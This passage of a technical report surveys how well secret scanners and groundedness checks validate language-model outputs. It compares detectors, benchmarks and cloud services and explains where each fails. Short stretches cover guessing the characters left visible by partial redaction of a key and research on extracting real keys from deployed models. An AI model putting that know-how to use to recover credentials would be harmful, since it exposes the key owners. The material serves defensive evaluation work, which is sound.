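Users might not notice such losses. Suppose a scanner raises 1,000 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Removing 76% of the false alerts raises precision from 50% to about 81%. If the new step also dismissed 100 of the correct alerts, precision would still be about 79%, so the alerts would seem almost as trustworthy.

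### What a partly covered key reveals

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on CredData, Samsung's collection of code files with labelled credentials. It had a precision of 0.747 and a recall of 0.965 when scored by token. Its F1 was 0.617 when scored by exact span, partly because many flags overlapped a credential but had the wrong boundaries.

The risk from partial redaction depends on which characters remain visible. If redaction leaves only the first four characters of a random 40-character key visible, an attacker still has to guess 36, which is impossible in practice. If it hides only the last four, and each can be any of 64 characters, there are 16.8 million possibilities. At 100 guesses per second, trying them all takes less than two days, unless the provider blocks the attempts. Passwords are even more vulnerable, because a partly redacted password such as `[SECRET]2026!`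 leaves little more than a word to guess.

A flag can also cover too much text. If it includes the closing quotation mark in a line of code, redaction will break the program. One remedy is to treat quotation marks and spaces as boundaries and extend or trim each flag to match. This doesn't help with passwords that contain spaces, or with private keys, which usually run over many lines.

Privacy Filter's token recall of 0.965 is the share of credential tokens it found, so a long key affects the score more than a short password does. If a file contained one private key of 1,000 tokens and ten passwords of three tokens each, a detector that found only the key would have a token recall of 97%, despite finding just one of the 11 credentials.

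### How open scanners compare

Scanners that developers built for repositories can do badly on other text, even when it is still code. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on JavaScript that one organisation's web applications sent to users' browsers. The code contained 194 known credentials. Results for three of the scanners were:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
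|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter (Gorijala's own) | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 4.3% | 32.5% |

TruffleHog and SecretFinder found none of the 54 keys for a Microsoft gateway service. These keys consist of 32 hexadecimal digits, and neither scanner had a rule for them. SecretFinder also raised 1,402 false alarms, mostly because its general patterns matched the fingerprints and identifiers that build software adds to web code.

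Gorijala added six custom rules to TruffleHog for types of credential that were common in this code, which raised its recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 credentials. A company that knows which kinds of key it uses could also add rules for them. The comparison covers only one organisation, and Gorijala doesn't claim that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

Mishra compared three scanners on ten types of key and declined to rank them. Mishra's scanner found all ten types, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how realistic the fake keys were, and TruffleHog found six. Each scanner found either every sample of a type or none, so the 400 test keys provided only ten independent observations, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the differences.

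The test also put TruffleHog at a disadvantage because each file contained only one key. TruffleHog ignored AWS identifiers that appeared alone but reported all of them when the matching secret was nearby. For the key types it covered, its detection rate rose from 67% with one key per file to 100% with several. The number of false alarms also depended on the test material. On invented harmless strings, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On three real open-source projects, Mishra's scanner reported 10 findings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

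### From repositories to model outputs

Real credentials appear in conversations with language models, but harmless lookalikes are much more common. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of ChatGPT conversations that contain code and found strings matching credential patterns in 1,380 of them. Many of these strings were placeholders that the model had written for the user to fill in. The researchers trained a small classifier to remove placeholders, using features such as entropy and the proportion of digits. They then read the 209 remaining conversations and found real secrets in 111.

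The classifier was 99.7% accurate on synthetic strings like those it had trained on, but only 53% of what it kept from the real conversations contained a real secret. Developers who test a validator only on keys and placeholders they generated themselves could overestimate how well it will work on real text.

In 84 of the 111 conversations, the user had supplied the secret. When a programmer pastes in code that contains a key and asks for a correction, the model will often return the key with the corrected code. The programmer already has the key, so returning it leaks nothing to anyone new, and redacting it could break the program. Even if the model had produced the secret itself in all of the other 27, those would be only 2% of the original matches. But most of the conversations used GPT-3.5 and came from a general chatbot with no company documents to leak, so they are weak evidence of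 how often an assistant with access to internal pages would disclose a key.

Sample keys can pass every check based on a string's appearance. AWS's documentation uses `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, which fits the official format and has an entropy of about 3.7 bits per character, roughly the same as a commit hash. A coding assistant might well print it when someone asks how to connect to AWS. Developers can add well-known samples to an allow list, but they can't anticipate every fake key a model might generate. Even Privacy Filter sometimes redacts sample keys, which de Bourcy and colleagues list among its known failures.

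Models also write passwords directly into the programs they generate. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists this among the most common weaknesses in such code, often in database connections. An invented password exposes nothing when the model generates it, but it becomes a security problem if a developer keeps it in the finished program. A warning may therefore be more useful than redaction.

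Prose answers lack much of the evidence that repository scanners use. In "use the access key AKIA… on our label page", for example, no variable or database call shows what the string does. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which is about add-on instructions for agents, says that detectors built for strings in code don't cover credentials in ordinary-language instructions or in printed output that a model then reads.

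The number of harmless lookalikes also affects precision. Suppose an assistant writes a million answers, of which 50,000 contain a sample or invented key and 100 contain a real leaked one. With the error rates of Rahman and colleagues' fine-tuned model, a validator would catch about 98 of the leaks and flag 133 harmless answers, for a precision of 42%. With GPT-4o's error rates, it would flag about 3,400 harmless answers and precision would fall below 3%.

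Unlike a repository scanner, an output validator can use the model's input as evidence. If a key in the answer also appears in an internal page that the system fetched, the model probably copied it, and the validator should block the answer. If the key appears only in the user's own message, returning it is usually harmless. If it appears in neither, the model probably invented it, although it may have memorised a real key from its training data. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, recovered real keys from deployed models and found that invented keys are more likely than real ones to contain repeated fragments.

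## How an answer is checked against its sources

A groundedness check has to compare the meaning of a claim with the meaning of its source, because models usually reword their sources. For example, "Refunds take five working days" supports "You'll have your money back within a week", though the two sentences share no words. This makes a claim harder to trace than a leaked key, which a validator can trace with a text search because the key is identical in the answer and on the page it came from.

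### Groundedness and truth

An answer is grounded if the supplied sources support every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. Suppose the blender shop's refund policy allows returns within 30 days. Its page about return labels still lists free postage, which the shop stopped offering last month. Staff also refund faulty appliances for up to 60 days, but no page mentions this.

| | True | False |
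|---|---|---|
| Supported by the sources | "You can return items within 30 days." | "Return postage is free." |
| Not supported | "Faulty appliances qualify for a full refund within 60 days." | "We will also send you a free toaster." |

A perfect groundedness check would pass both claims in the top row and reject both in the bottom row, so the customer would get a false promise about postage and never hear about the 60-day rule. A better checking model wouldn't prevent this, because the errors are in the shop's pages.

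An unsupported claim can either contradict the sources or add something to them. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a news text about Apple shares reaching record highs. The claim that the shares fell sharply contradicts the text, while the claim that demand for the iPhone X helped drive the rise adds something the text doesn't mention. Many checks, including HalluGuard, lose useful information by giving both the same label, since a contradiction is nearly always an error but an addition may be harmless general knowledge.

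The usual names for the two kinds of hallucination, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", have different meanings in different papers. Bergeron and colleagues call contradictions "intrinsic" and additions "extrinsic". *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for errors that come from the model's own knowledge and "extrinsic" for any failure to match the supplied passages.

### From claims to a score

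Most checks rely on entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. A model trained for natural language inference (NLI) takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Groundedness checks often use only the probability of entailment.

An answer usually contains several claims, and the sources may be too long for a small NLI model to process at once. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe how the software company Deepchecks deals with this:

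1. Split the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens.
2. Drop text that makes no factual claim, such as greetings and titles.
3. Split the sources into short passages.
4. Find the passages most relevant to each claim.
5. Score each claim against each of those passages with an NLI model.
6. Combine the scores into one for the whole answer, with extra weight on the low ones.

Deepchecks tested its procedure on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six language models, with the unsupported words marked by people. Using publicly available models, the procedure identified answers with unsupported content with an F1 of 0.72. Deepchecks' own natural language inference (NLI) model and other improvements raised the F1 to 0.83. Precision was lowest, at 64%, on texts written from structured business records, which are hard to split into sensible passages.

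If *e*(*d*, *c*) is the probability that passage *d* entails claim *c*, the support for a claim is usually its highest score over all the passages:

support(*c*) = max over *j* of *e*(*d*ⱼ, *c*).

*MiniCheck* (2024) uses the same rule, so one supporting document is enough. The scores form a grid, which *SummaC* (2021) calls a pair matrix. Here is one with invented scores for an answer from the shop's assistant:

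| Claim | Refund policy | Label page | Payment page | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can return items within 30 days | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| You don't need the original box | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Return postage is free | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| The refund goes to the card you paid with | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Faulty appliances qualify for 60 days | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

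The last step turns the five support scores into a verdict. AlignScore, the model that NVIDIA's library uses with a threshold of 0.7, averages the scores, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). The mean here is (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.96 + 0.12) ÷ 5 = 0.796, so the answer passes despite its invented refund rule. If the verdict used the lowest score, 0.12, the answer would fail.

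An error is easier to miss in a longer answer when claim scores are averaged. If every other claim scores 0.965, one claim at 0.12 brings the mean below 0.7 only when the answer has three claims or fewer. An invented rule could therefore pass the check if the answer also contains enough correct statements.

Using the minimum score has the opposite problem. If the NLI model wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully grounded answer with ten claims fails 26% of the time. Giving low scores extra weight, as in Deepchecks' procedure, is a compromise. A validator that can remove or retry single sentences doesn't need a combined score, because it can act on each claim separately.

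### What can go wrong along the way

A claim can be a whole sentence or a single fact. Suppose the assistant writes "You can return the blender within 30 days and collect a free toaster." A check that treats the sentence as one claim would reject all of it, including the correct return period. Splitting it into two facts shows which half is wrong but requires more checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography.

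Splitting sentences into smaller claims barely changed accuracy in *MiniCheck*'s tests. GPT-4's score rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of running the test set doubled from $107 to $212. The best MiniCheck model's accuracy fell slightly. Rewriting sentences so that they make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the blender", didn't help either, possibly because the models could infer what "it" meant from the document.

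Dropping non-factual text before the check can also let errors through. A filter can safely drop "I'm sorry about the blender," which needs no source. But "We will call you to arrange the pickup" is a promise, and if the filter drops it as a pleasantry, the validator never checks whether the shop offers pickups.

Using a claim's highest score across passages gives it many chances to pass. If an irrelevant passage wrongly scores above the threshold 1% of the time, an unsupported claim compared with 20 such passages has an 18% chance of passing if the errors are independent. Comparing each claim with only the few most relevant passages reduces this risk, as long as the search finds the right ones.

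The rule also ignores conflicts between sources. For example, an employee might have made an exception and written in an old ticket that faulty appliances qualify for a refund within 60 days. The claim would then score highly against that ticket, even if the refund policy contradicted it.

The same rule rejects claims that need two passages together. Suppose the product page contains "The BX-200 blender is part of our Premium range" and the guarantee page contains "Premium products have a two-year guarantee." The assistant correctly tells a customer that the BX-200 has a two-year guarantee. An NLI model might give these scores:

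| Source | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| Product page alone | 0.06 |
| Guarantee page alone | 0.21 |
| Both pages together | 0.97 |

The claim's highest score against a single page is 0.21, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects it, even though the sources entail it. The same can happen within one long document if the two supporting sentences fall into different chunks. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) uses overlapping chunks, which helps only when the sentences are close together.

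When the evidence for a claim is spread across several passages, the model can be given those passages together. Checking every pair takes a lot of computation, since 20 passages form 190 pairs for each claim, so it's more practical to join the most relevant passages into a single text. This wasn't necessary for any of the test sets in *MiniCheck*, but those sets didn't require evidence from separate documents. It will be necessary more often for an assistant that combines product pages with general policies.

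### Classifiers that mark unsupported spans

LettuceDetect checks the answer token by token instead of splitting it into claims. Kovács and Recski trained its encoder on RAGTruth to process the sources, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. The encoder gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported, and software merges neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into spans. Because the encoder processes all the passages together, it can in principle combine information from them.

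One RAGTruth answer explains quartiles, the values that divide data into four equal parts. According to the source, the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the answer gives "highest 75%". The human label covers only those two words, which locates the error far more precisely than rejecting the whole sentence would. Deleting them would remove the sentence's main point, so it is better to highlight spans like this or generate the answer again than to redact them.

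The larger version of LettuceDetect is better at detecting that an answer contains unsupported text than at locating that text. Its F1 was 0.79 for whole answers and 0.59 for spans, which Kovács and Recski scored by character overlap. It found 54% of the unsupported text, and 65% of the text it marked was unsupported. Whole-answer F1 was 0.89 on texts written from business records, 0.70 on question answering and 0.60 on news summaries. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends span marking to code and tool output.

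### Small models trained to check claims

*MiniCheck* showed in 2024 that a small model could check claims almost as well as GPT-4 at about a four-hundredth of the cost. To create the training data, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one of these sentences produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model can tell the two documents apart only by checking every fact and combining sentences.

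HalluGuard, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, takes a document and a claim, writes out its reasoning, and returns a label with a justification that cites the document. To train it, Bergeron and colleagues had a language model write 86,024 claims about web texts, half of them supported by the texts. A large model and a very small one then judged each claim, and the researchers trained HalluGuard to prefer the large model's response. They kept only cases where the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models both preferred its response.

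Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a model catches and the share of supported claims that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. In the final version of their paper, their model scores 77.1% across a collection of fact-checking datasets, ahead of GPT-4o at 75.9%. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck does slightly better, at 77.4%.

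Balanced accuracy can be high even when most flags are wrong. The 2025 version of HalluGuard scored 84.0% on the RAGTruth part of the collection. It caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 supported ones, so its precision was only 41% (984 of 2,380 flags). Blocking every answer with a flagged claim would therefore withhold many good answers.

HalluGuard also depends heavily on its written reasoning. Skipping the reasoning saves time, but it lowered the 2025 version's overall score from 75.7% to 67.6% and its RAGTruth score by 21.8 points.

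### Language models as judges

A developer can instead give the sources, the question and the answer to a general-purpose language model and ask whether the answer is grounded. This requires no training. The prompt can define what counts as grounded, for instance by allowing apologies and simple arithmetic, and the model can combine information from several passages.

A language model used as a judge can flag too much or too little, depending on the model and the prompt. In the RAGTruth results that Kovács and Recski collected, GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the answers with unsupported content, but only 46.9% of its flags were correct. Microsoft reported the opposite problem when it introduced Azure's groundedness check, saying that simply asking a language model had missed too many ungrounded claims.

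Marking the exact words was much harder. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for spans was 0.28, less than half of LettuceDetect's. LettuceDetect had the advantage of training on RAGTruth's labels, and GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so newer judges are probably better.

### Probes that read a second model's hidden states

A language model represents each token as a vector, called a hidden state, at every layer. Hidden states can contain information that never appears in what the model writes. A probe is a small classifier designed to extract that information. Earlier probes for unsupported claims used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, but a developer can't see those states if the model runs behind a company's API.

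Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got around this with a second model, the observer. The observer processes the sources, the question and the finished answer in one pass and writes nothing. Software then takes the hidden states from a layer near the middle and averages them over the answer's tokens. It leaves out the tokens of the sources, which are the same whether the answer is faithful or not. The result is a single vector **h**, and the probability that the answer contains something unsupported is

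*P* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where σ again squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The probe learned the weights **w** and the constant *b* from 15,090 labelled RAGTruth answers.

Rathmayr and colleagues mainly report AUROC, the chance that a random ungrounded answer gets a higher score than a random grounded one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 with observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The same models reached only 0.418 to 0.728 when asked directly whether the answer was unsupported, so their hidden states apparently contain information that their verdicts don't convey. But every model was given the same prompt, and better prompts might narrow the gap.

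A detector can rank answers well and still have a poor default threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763, below LettuceDetect's 0.792 on the same answers. The probe's F1 fell to 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only about 10% had unsupported content. Combining the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820. The two detectors have different strengths, and the probe's advantage was largest on summaries.

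The probe gives one probability for the whole answer, so it can't show which claim is wrong. It also has to run with the observer it was trained on, at the same numerical precision. An accidental mismatch during development lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The software truncates inputs longer than 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end, where the answer is. No test input was that long, but a system that retrieves many pages could exceed the limit and leave part of the answer unchecked.

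### Why repeated sampling measures consistency

Some methods, such as SelfCheckGPT, put the same question to the model several times and measure how much its answers differ, without comparing them with the sources. The theory is that made-up answers vary more than answers based on facts the model has learned. Semantic entropy, another such method, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the Shannon entropy of the groups, much as secret scanners do with the characters of a string. The entropy is high when the answers are spread evenly over many meanings.

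Suppose the shop's assistant learned in training that many shops refund faulty appliances within 60 days. It is asked about refunds ten times and gives the 60-day rule every time. The entropy is 0, the best possible score, but no source supports the rule. Now suppose a customer asks how to get a return label, and the shop's pages list two ways, printing it at home and collecting it at a post office. If five answers mention printing and five mention the post office, the entropy is 1 bit, although all ten answers are grounded.

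Inconsistency between sampled answers is still a useful warning sign when there are no sources to check against. When sources are available, sampling is a compute-intensive substitute for comparing the answer with them. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, which adds seconds to each reply.

The methods compare as follows:

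| Method | Input | Output | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment procedure (Gerner and colleagues) | Claims and passages, in pairs | A score per claim, then one per answer | One run of a small model per pair | F1 of 0.83 |
| LettuceDetect | Sources, question, answer | Unsupported spans | 53 to 81 milliseconds per answer | F1 of 0.76 to 0.79 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | A document and a sentence | Supported or not | $0.24 for 13,000 checks | Balanced accuracy of 74.7% |
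| HalluGuard | A document and a claim | A label and a justification | Writing a short text for each claim | Balanced accuracy of 77.1% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | A document and a sentence | Supported or not | $107 for 13,000 checks | Balanced accuracy of 75.3% |
| Grounding Probe | Sources, question, answer | One probability per answer | 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer | AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several answers to one question | A consistency score | Several extra answers | F1 of 0.59 |

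The results can't be ranked against each other because F1, balanced accuracy and AUROC measure different things. The four F1 and AUROC entries cover whole answers from RAGTruth, while the balanced accuracy figures come from collections of single claims. The dollar amounts are 2024 prices.

### What the cloud services offer

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell groundedness checks that work on any model's answers. The developer has to supply the sources in each case.

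| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Up to 100,000 characters | Up to 55,000 characters | Up to 200 passages of 10,000 characters |
| Question | Up to 1,000 characters | Optional, 3 words to 7,500 characters | Not used |
| Answer | Up to 5,000 characters | Up to 7,500 characters | Up to 4,096 words and full stops |
| Result | A grounding score and a relevance score | Yes or no, the ungrounded share and the flagged text | A support score, with citations for each sentence |
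| Threshold | 0 to 0.99 for each score | None | 0 to 1 for citations, 0.6 by default |

#### Amazon Bedrock

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains its grounding and relevance scores with a source that names the capitals of the UK and Japan. If the user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score, because it doesn't answer the question. If either score is below its threshold, Bedrock can block the answer or just report the detection.

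Bedrock evaluates all the supplied sources together, so it can check a claim that depends on two pages. But its default setting, the Classic tier, lowers the grounding score for anything the sources don't state, including reasonable inferences. It might penalise the assistant for telling the customer that a blender delivered 40 days ago is past the 30-day limit. The newer Standard tier accepts reasoning and conversational text. AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for such uses and advises developers to test again when they switch tiers, because the same answer can get a different score.

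Bedrock's other filters, including the one for personal data, skip text that the developer marks only as a grounding source. If the old ticket with the other customer's phone number is among the sources, the personal-data filter won't detect the number there, but it can still catch it in the answer.

#### Google Cloud

Google's service treats each sentence as one claim, and a sentence that is only partly right counts as ungrounded. It skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes the support score as a rough estimate of the share of claims that the sources support. This score has the same weakness as the mean, because an answer with one unsupported claim out of five would still score about 0.8. In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but lists Brad Pitt among the actors, and scores 0.54. Developers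 can also request a score for each claim and take the minimum themselves.

The threshold of 0.6 controls which citations Google returns. It doesn't block anything, so the developer has to decide what to do with a low support score. Citations also need checking. In another of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a passage that contains no release date. The date is in the other passage, so this may be a mistake in the documentation.

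Google promises a response in under half a second. The response gives each claim's position in bytes, and letters such as "é" take up more than one byte. A validator that treats these positions as character counts could therefore delete the wrong text.

#### Azure

Microsoft built Azure's check on a language model fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI). The developer chooses a medical or general setting and states whether the answer is a summary or a reply to a question. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the check works only in English.

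The fast mode of Microsoft's groundedness detection returns a verdict without an explanation. To get explanations, developers have to connect their own GPT-4 Turbo model, according to the Chinese-language quickstart guide *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*. The guide lists no threshold setting, but a developer could apply a threshold to the share of the answer flagged as ungrounded.

Azure can also rewrite an ungrounded answer to match the sources. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the source names a patient as Jane, so the service changes "The patient name is Kevin" to "The patient name is Jane". The rewritten answer is only as accurate as the sources. If the shop's assistant correctly told a customer that return postage costs money, the service could make the answer wrong by changing it to match the outdated page.

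A groundedness check can fail on long text without warning. In March 2025, J C reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* that Azure's check flagged an ungrounded text of 750 characters but passed one of 751, although the documented limit was 7,500. Microsoft's support staff confirmed the bug in April and had no date for a fix. Until the bug was fixed, an unchecked long answer would have looked the same as a grounded one. Developers can test for this by adding a false sentence to the end of a long answer and seeing whether the service flags it.

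## How accurate groundedness checks are and which errors they cannot see

A groundedness check can be wrong about whether the sources support a claim. It can also be right about this and still pass a wrong answer if the sources are false or incomplete. Benchmarks mostly measure the first kind of error, and published accuracy figures range from barely better than guessing to over 90%.

### RAGTruth and its successors

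Since 2024, researchers have often compared groundedness checks on RAGTruth, the hand-labelled collection on which Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect. Its test set has 2,700 answers. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the share with unsupported text at 34.9%. A detector that flagged every answer would therefore have an F1 of 0.52, which is the baseline for the scores that *Beyond Document Grounding* collects:

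| System | Year | F1 on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 2024 | 0.634 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 2024 | 0.787 |
| RAG-HAT | 2024 | 0.839 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 2025 | 0.792 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 2026 | 0.818 |

The best score in the table dates from 2024. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but the newer systems show no large improvement. Locating the unsupported words is still much harder than detecting a bad answer. The 2026 model's span-level F1 is 0.57, slightly below the original LettuceDetect's 0.59.

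Errors in the labels may be holding these scores down. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three language models judge 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean but a trained detector had flagged. The judges found unsupported text in 74%, 78% and 98% of them. The annotators may have missed some of it, since these answers were the most likely to contain something questionable. But Google's Gemma, the harshest judge, flagged more than 94% of the answers in every part of the experiment, so its verdicts are weak evidence. Only new human labels could settle whether the original ones are wrong.

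RAGTruth's answers also come from models from 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from more recent open-weight models to the tasks in 17 datasets, including RAGTruth, but the labels come from GPT-4o-mini instead of human annotators. The labels also measure whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the sources support it. The paper compares 16 detectors and finds that a detector's performance depends on the task and on the model that wrote the answers.

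RAGTruth marks unsupported words but not the passages that support the rest, so it can't be used to test whether a check passed a claim for the right reason. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) tested this separately for a method that returns the passage a sentence seems to depend on. A language model rated the passages returned for 556 supported sentences. It rated 36.9% of them as fully supporting the sentence and another 51.3% as partly supporting it. A validator that showed users this passage as proof would often show only part of the evidence.

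Detectors' errors affect more than individual answers, because companies also use detectors to rank language models. Vectara has published such a ranking since 2023, using its own detector, HHEM. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite the limitations of current detectors as a reason for developing a new one.

### Benchmarks that wording alone can solve

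In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a more serious flaw in other popular benchmarks. Four of the six they examined put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. If the blender shop built a test this way, the prompt might contain the customer's question along with both the correct answer, "30 days", and the hallucinated one, "60 days". A detector could then score well by picking up differences in wording, without judging whether anything was true.

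To measure the problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a baseline that never runs a language model. It represents each answer by the words it contains, gives rarer words more weight, and calculates how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. Its AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was as follows:

| Collection | Answers in the prompt? | AUROC from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 |
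| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth and HaluBench | No | About 0.50 |

Nobody could deploy this baseline, because a real validator has no reference answer to compare with. But a detector that reads a model's hidden states can pick up the same clue if the answers are in the prompt. A high score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

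On RAGTruth, where this shortcut doesn't exist, all 22 detection methods tested had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. Most of these methods read a model's hidden states or measure its consistency and don't compare claims with sources, so the result doesn't contradict the scores of detectors such as LettuceDetect.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's result seems to conflict with that of Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. The amount of training data probably explains much of the gap. Rathmayr's team used 15,090 labelled answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 and tested on another 100. One of their probes fitted 49,164 weights to those 400 answers.

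### Code, tool output and structured documents

RAGTruth covers ordinary prose and business records, but assistants also answer questions about code, test results and technical documents. The benchmark in *Beyond Document Grounding*, from July 2026, adds 74,285 examples of this kind. The researchers started with correct answers and had a language model propose small errors for half of them, such as a wrong version number or an invented function name. Software then inserted the errors, so the exact position of each one was known. In one example, only the invented function name `set_active_device` counts as an error, not the correct code around it.

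The best detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, had a span F1 of 0.689 across the whole test, which also includes RAGTruth and a multilingual collection called PsiloQA:

| Material | F1, whole answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions to software projects | 0.984 | 0.866 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Research papers | 0.942 | 0.749 |
| PsiloQA | 0.966 | 0.732 |
| Output of developer tools | 0.907 | 0.719 |
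| Code | 0.835 | 0.602 |
| RAGTruth | 0.818 | 0.574 |

RAGTruth, the collection with naturally occurring errors and human labels, has the lowest scores in the table. This suggests that planted errors are easier to find than real ones, at least for a detector trained on errors planted in the same way. Disputed labels may also lower the RAGTruth scores. Either way, the scores above 0.9 are probably higher than a detector would get on real answers.

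The code test was also hard on existing detectors. Four of them give a verdict on the whole answer, and 50.3% of the test answers contained an error:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| HHEM | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Lynx | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

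None of the four detectors did better than flagging everything, and MiniCheck's figures are indistinguishable from that baseline. Large language models used as judges also did badly, with a span F1 of at most 0.22. They often flagged correct new code because it wasn't in the repository. But a bug fix has to add something new, so the test counts new code as supported if it follows from the developer's request and uses functions that exist, a rule that detectors trained on prose could not have learned.

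The comparison isn't independent, because the researchers also developed LettuceDetect. But they kept the software projects in the test separate from those in the training data, and they reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the original test set and removed 23.

### Tests by vendors and outsiders

The largest reported gap between products comes from Blue Guardrails, which sells one of them. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven tools on answers to 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven language models answered each question from official European documents, and people marked the unsupported text in the resulting 483 answers. Blue Guardrails' own tool classified 94.4% of the answers correctly. The other six scored between 53.6% (Vectara's HHEM) and 62.3% (Amazon Bedrock).

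Blue Guardrails built the benchmark, ran its competitors' tools on it, and sells the tool that scored highest. Its tool and benchmark may share a definition of hallucination, and a similar concern applies to Opami's test of its own personal-data detector.

The low scores should also be compared with a baseline. Blue Guardrails reports that flagging every answer would be about 45% accurate, so about 55% of the answers were clean. A tool that flagged nothing would catch no errors but still be about 55% accurate, which is higher than HHEM's accuracy.

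A tool can fall below this baseline because of how the tester sets its threshold. For tools that return a score, Blue Guardrails chose the threshold with the highest F1. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 answers, of which 450 contain something unsupported. These invented figures show what different thresholds might do:

| Threshold | Bad answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
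| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| Flags few answers | 225 | 135 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Flags most answers | 428 | 440 | 0.65 | 54% |
| Flags everything | 450 | 550 | 0.62 | 45% |

F1 doesn't count clean answers that the detector correctly passes, so it is higher at the third setting, even though the second is ten percentage points more accurate. The same detector could look useful or worthless depending on the measure. HHEM's output could still contain some real information despite its 53.6%, and AUROC would have been a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

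Thresholds don't fully explain the results, however. Azure, Google Cloud and MiniCheck return the unsupported text directly, and their F1 for locating it was 22% to 24%, compared with 92.3% for Blue Guardrails. Long sources may have contributed to the low scores. Azure's limit of 55,000 characters excluded 189 of the 483 answers from its test. The effective sample is also smaller than 483, because the seven answers to each question tend to be similar.

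Another vendor's comparison produced a different ranking but also put the vendor that ran it first. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own tool and its version of MiniCheck at the top, ahead of Google Cloud and Azure.

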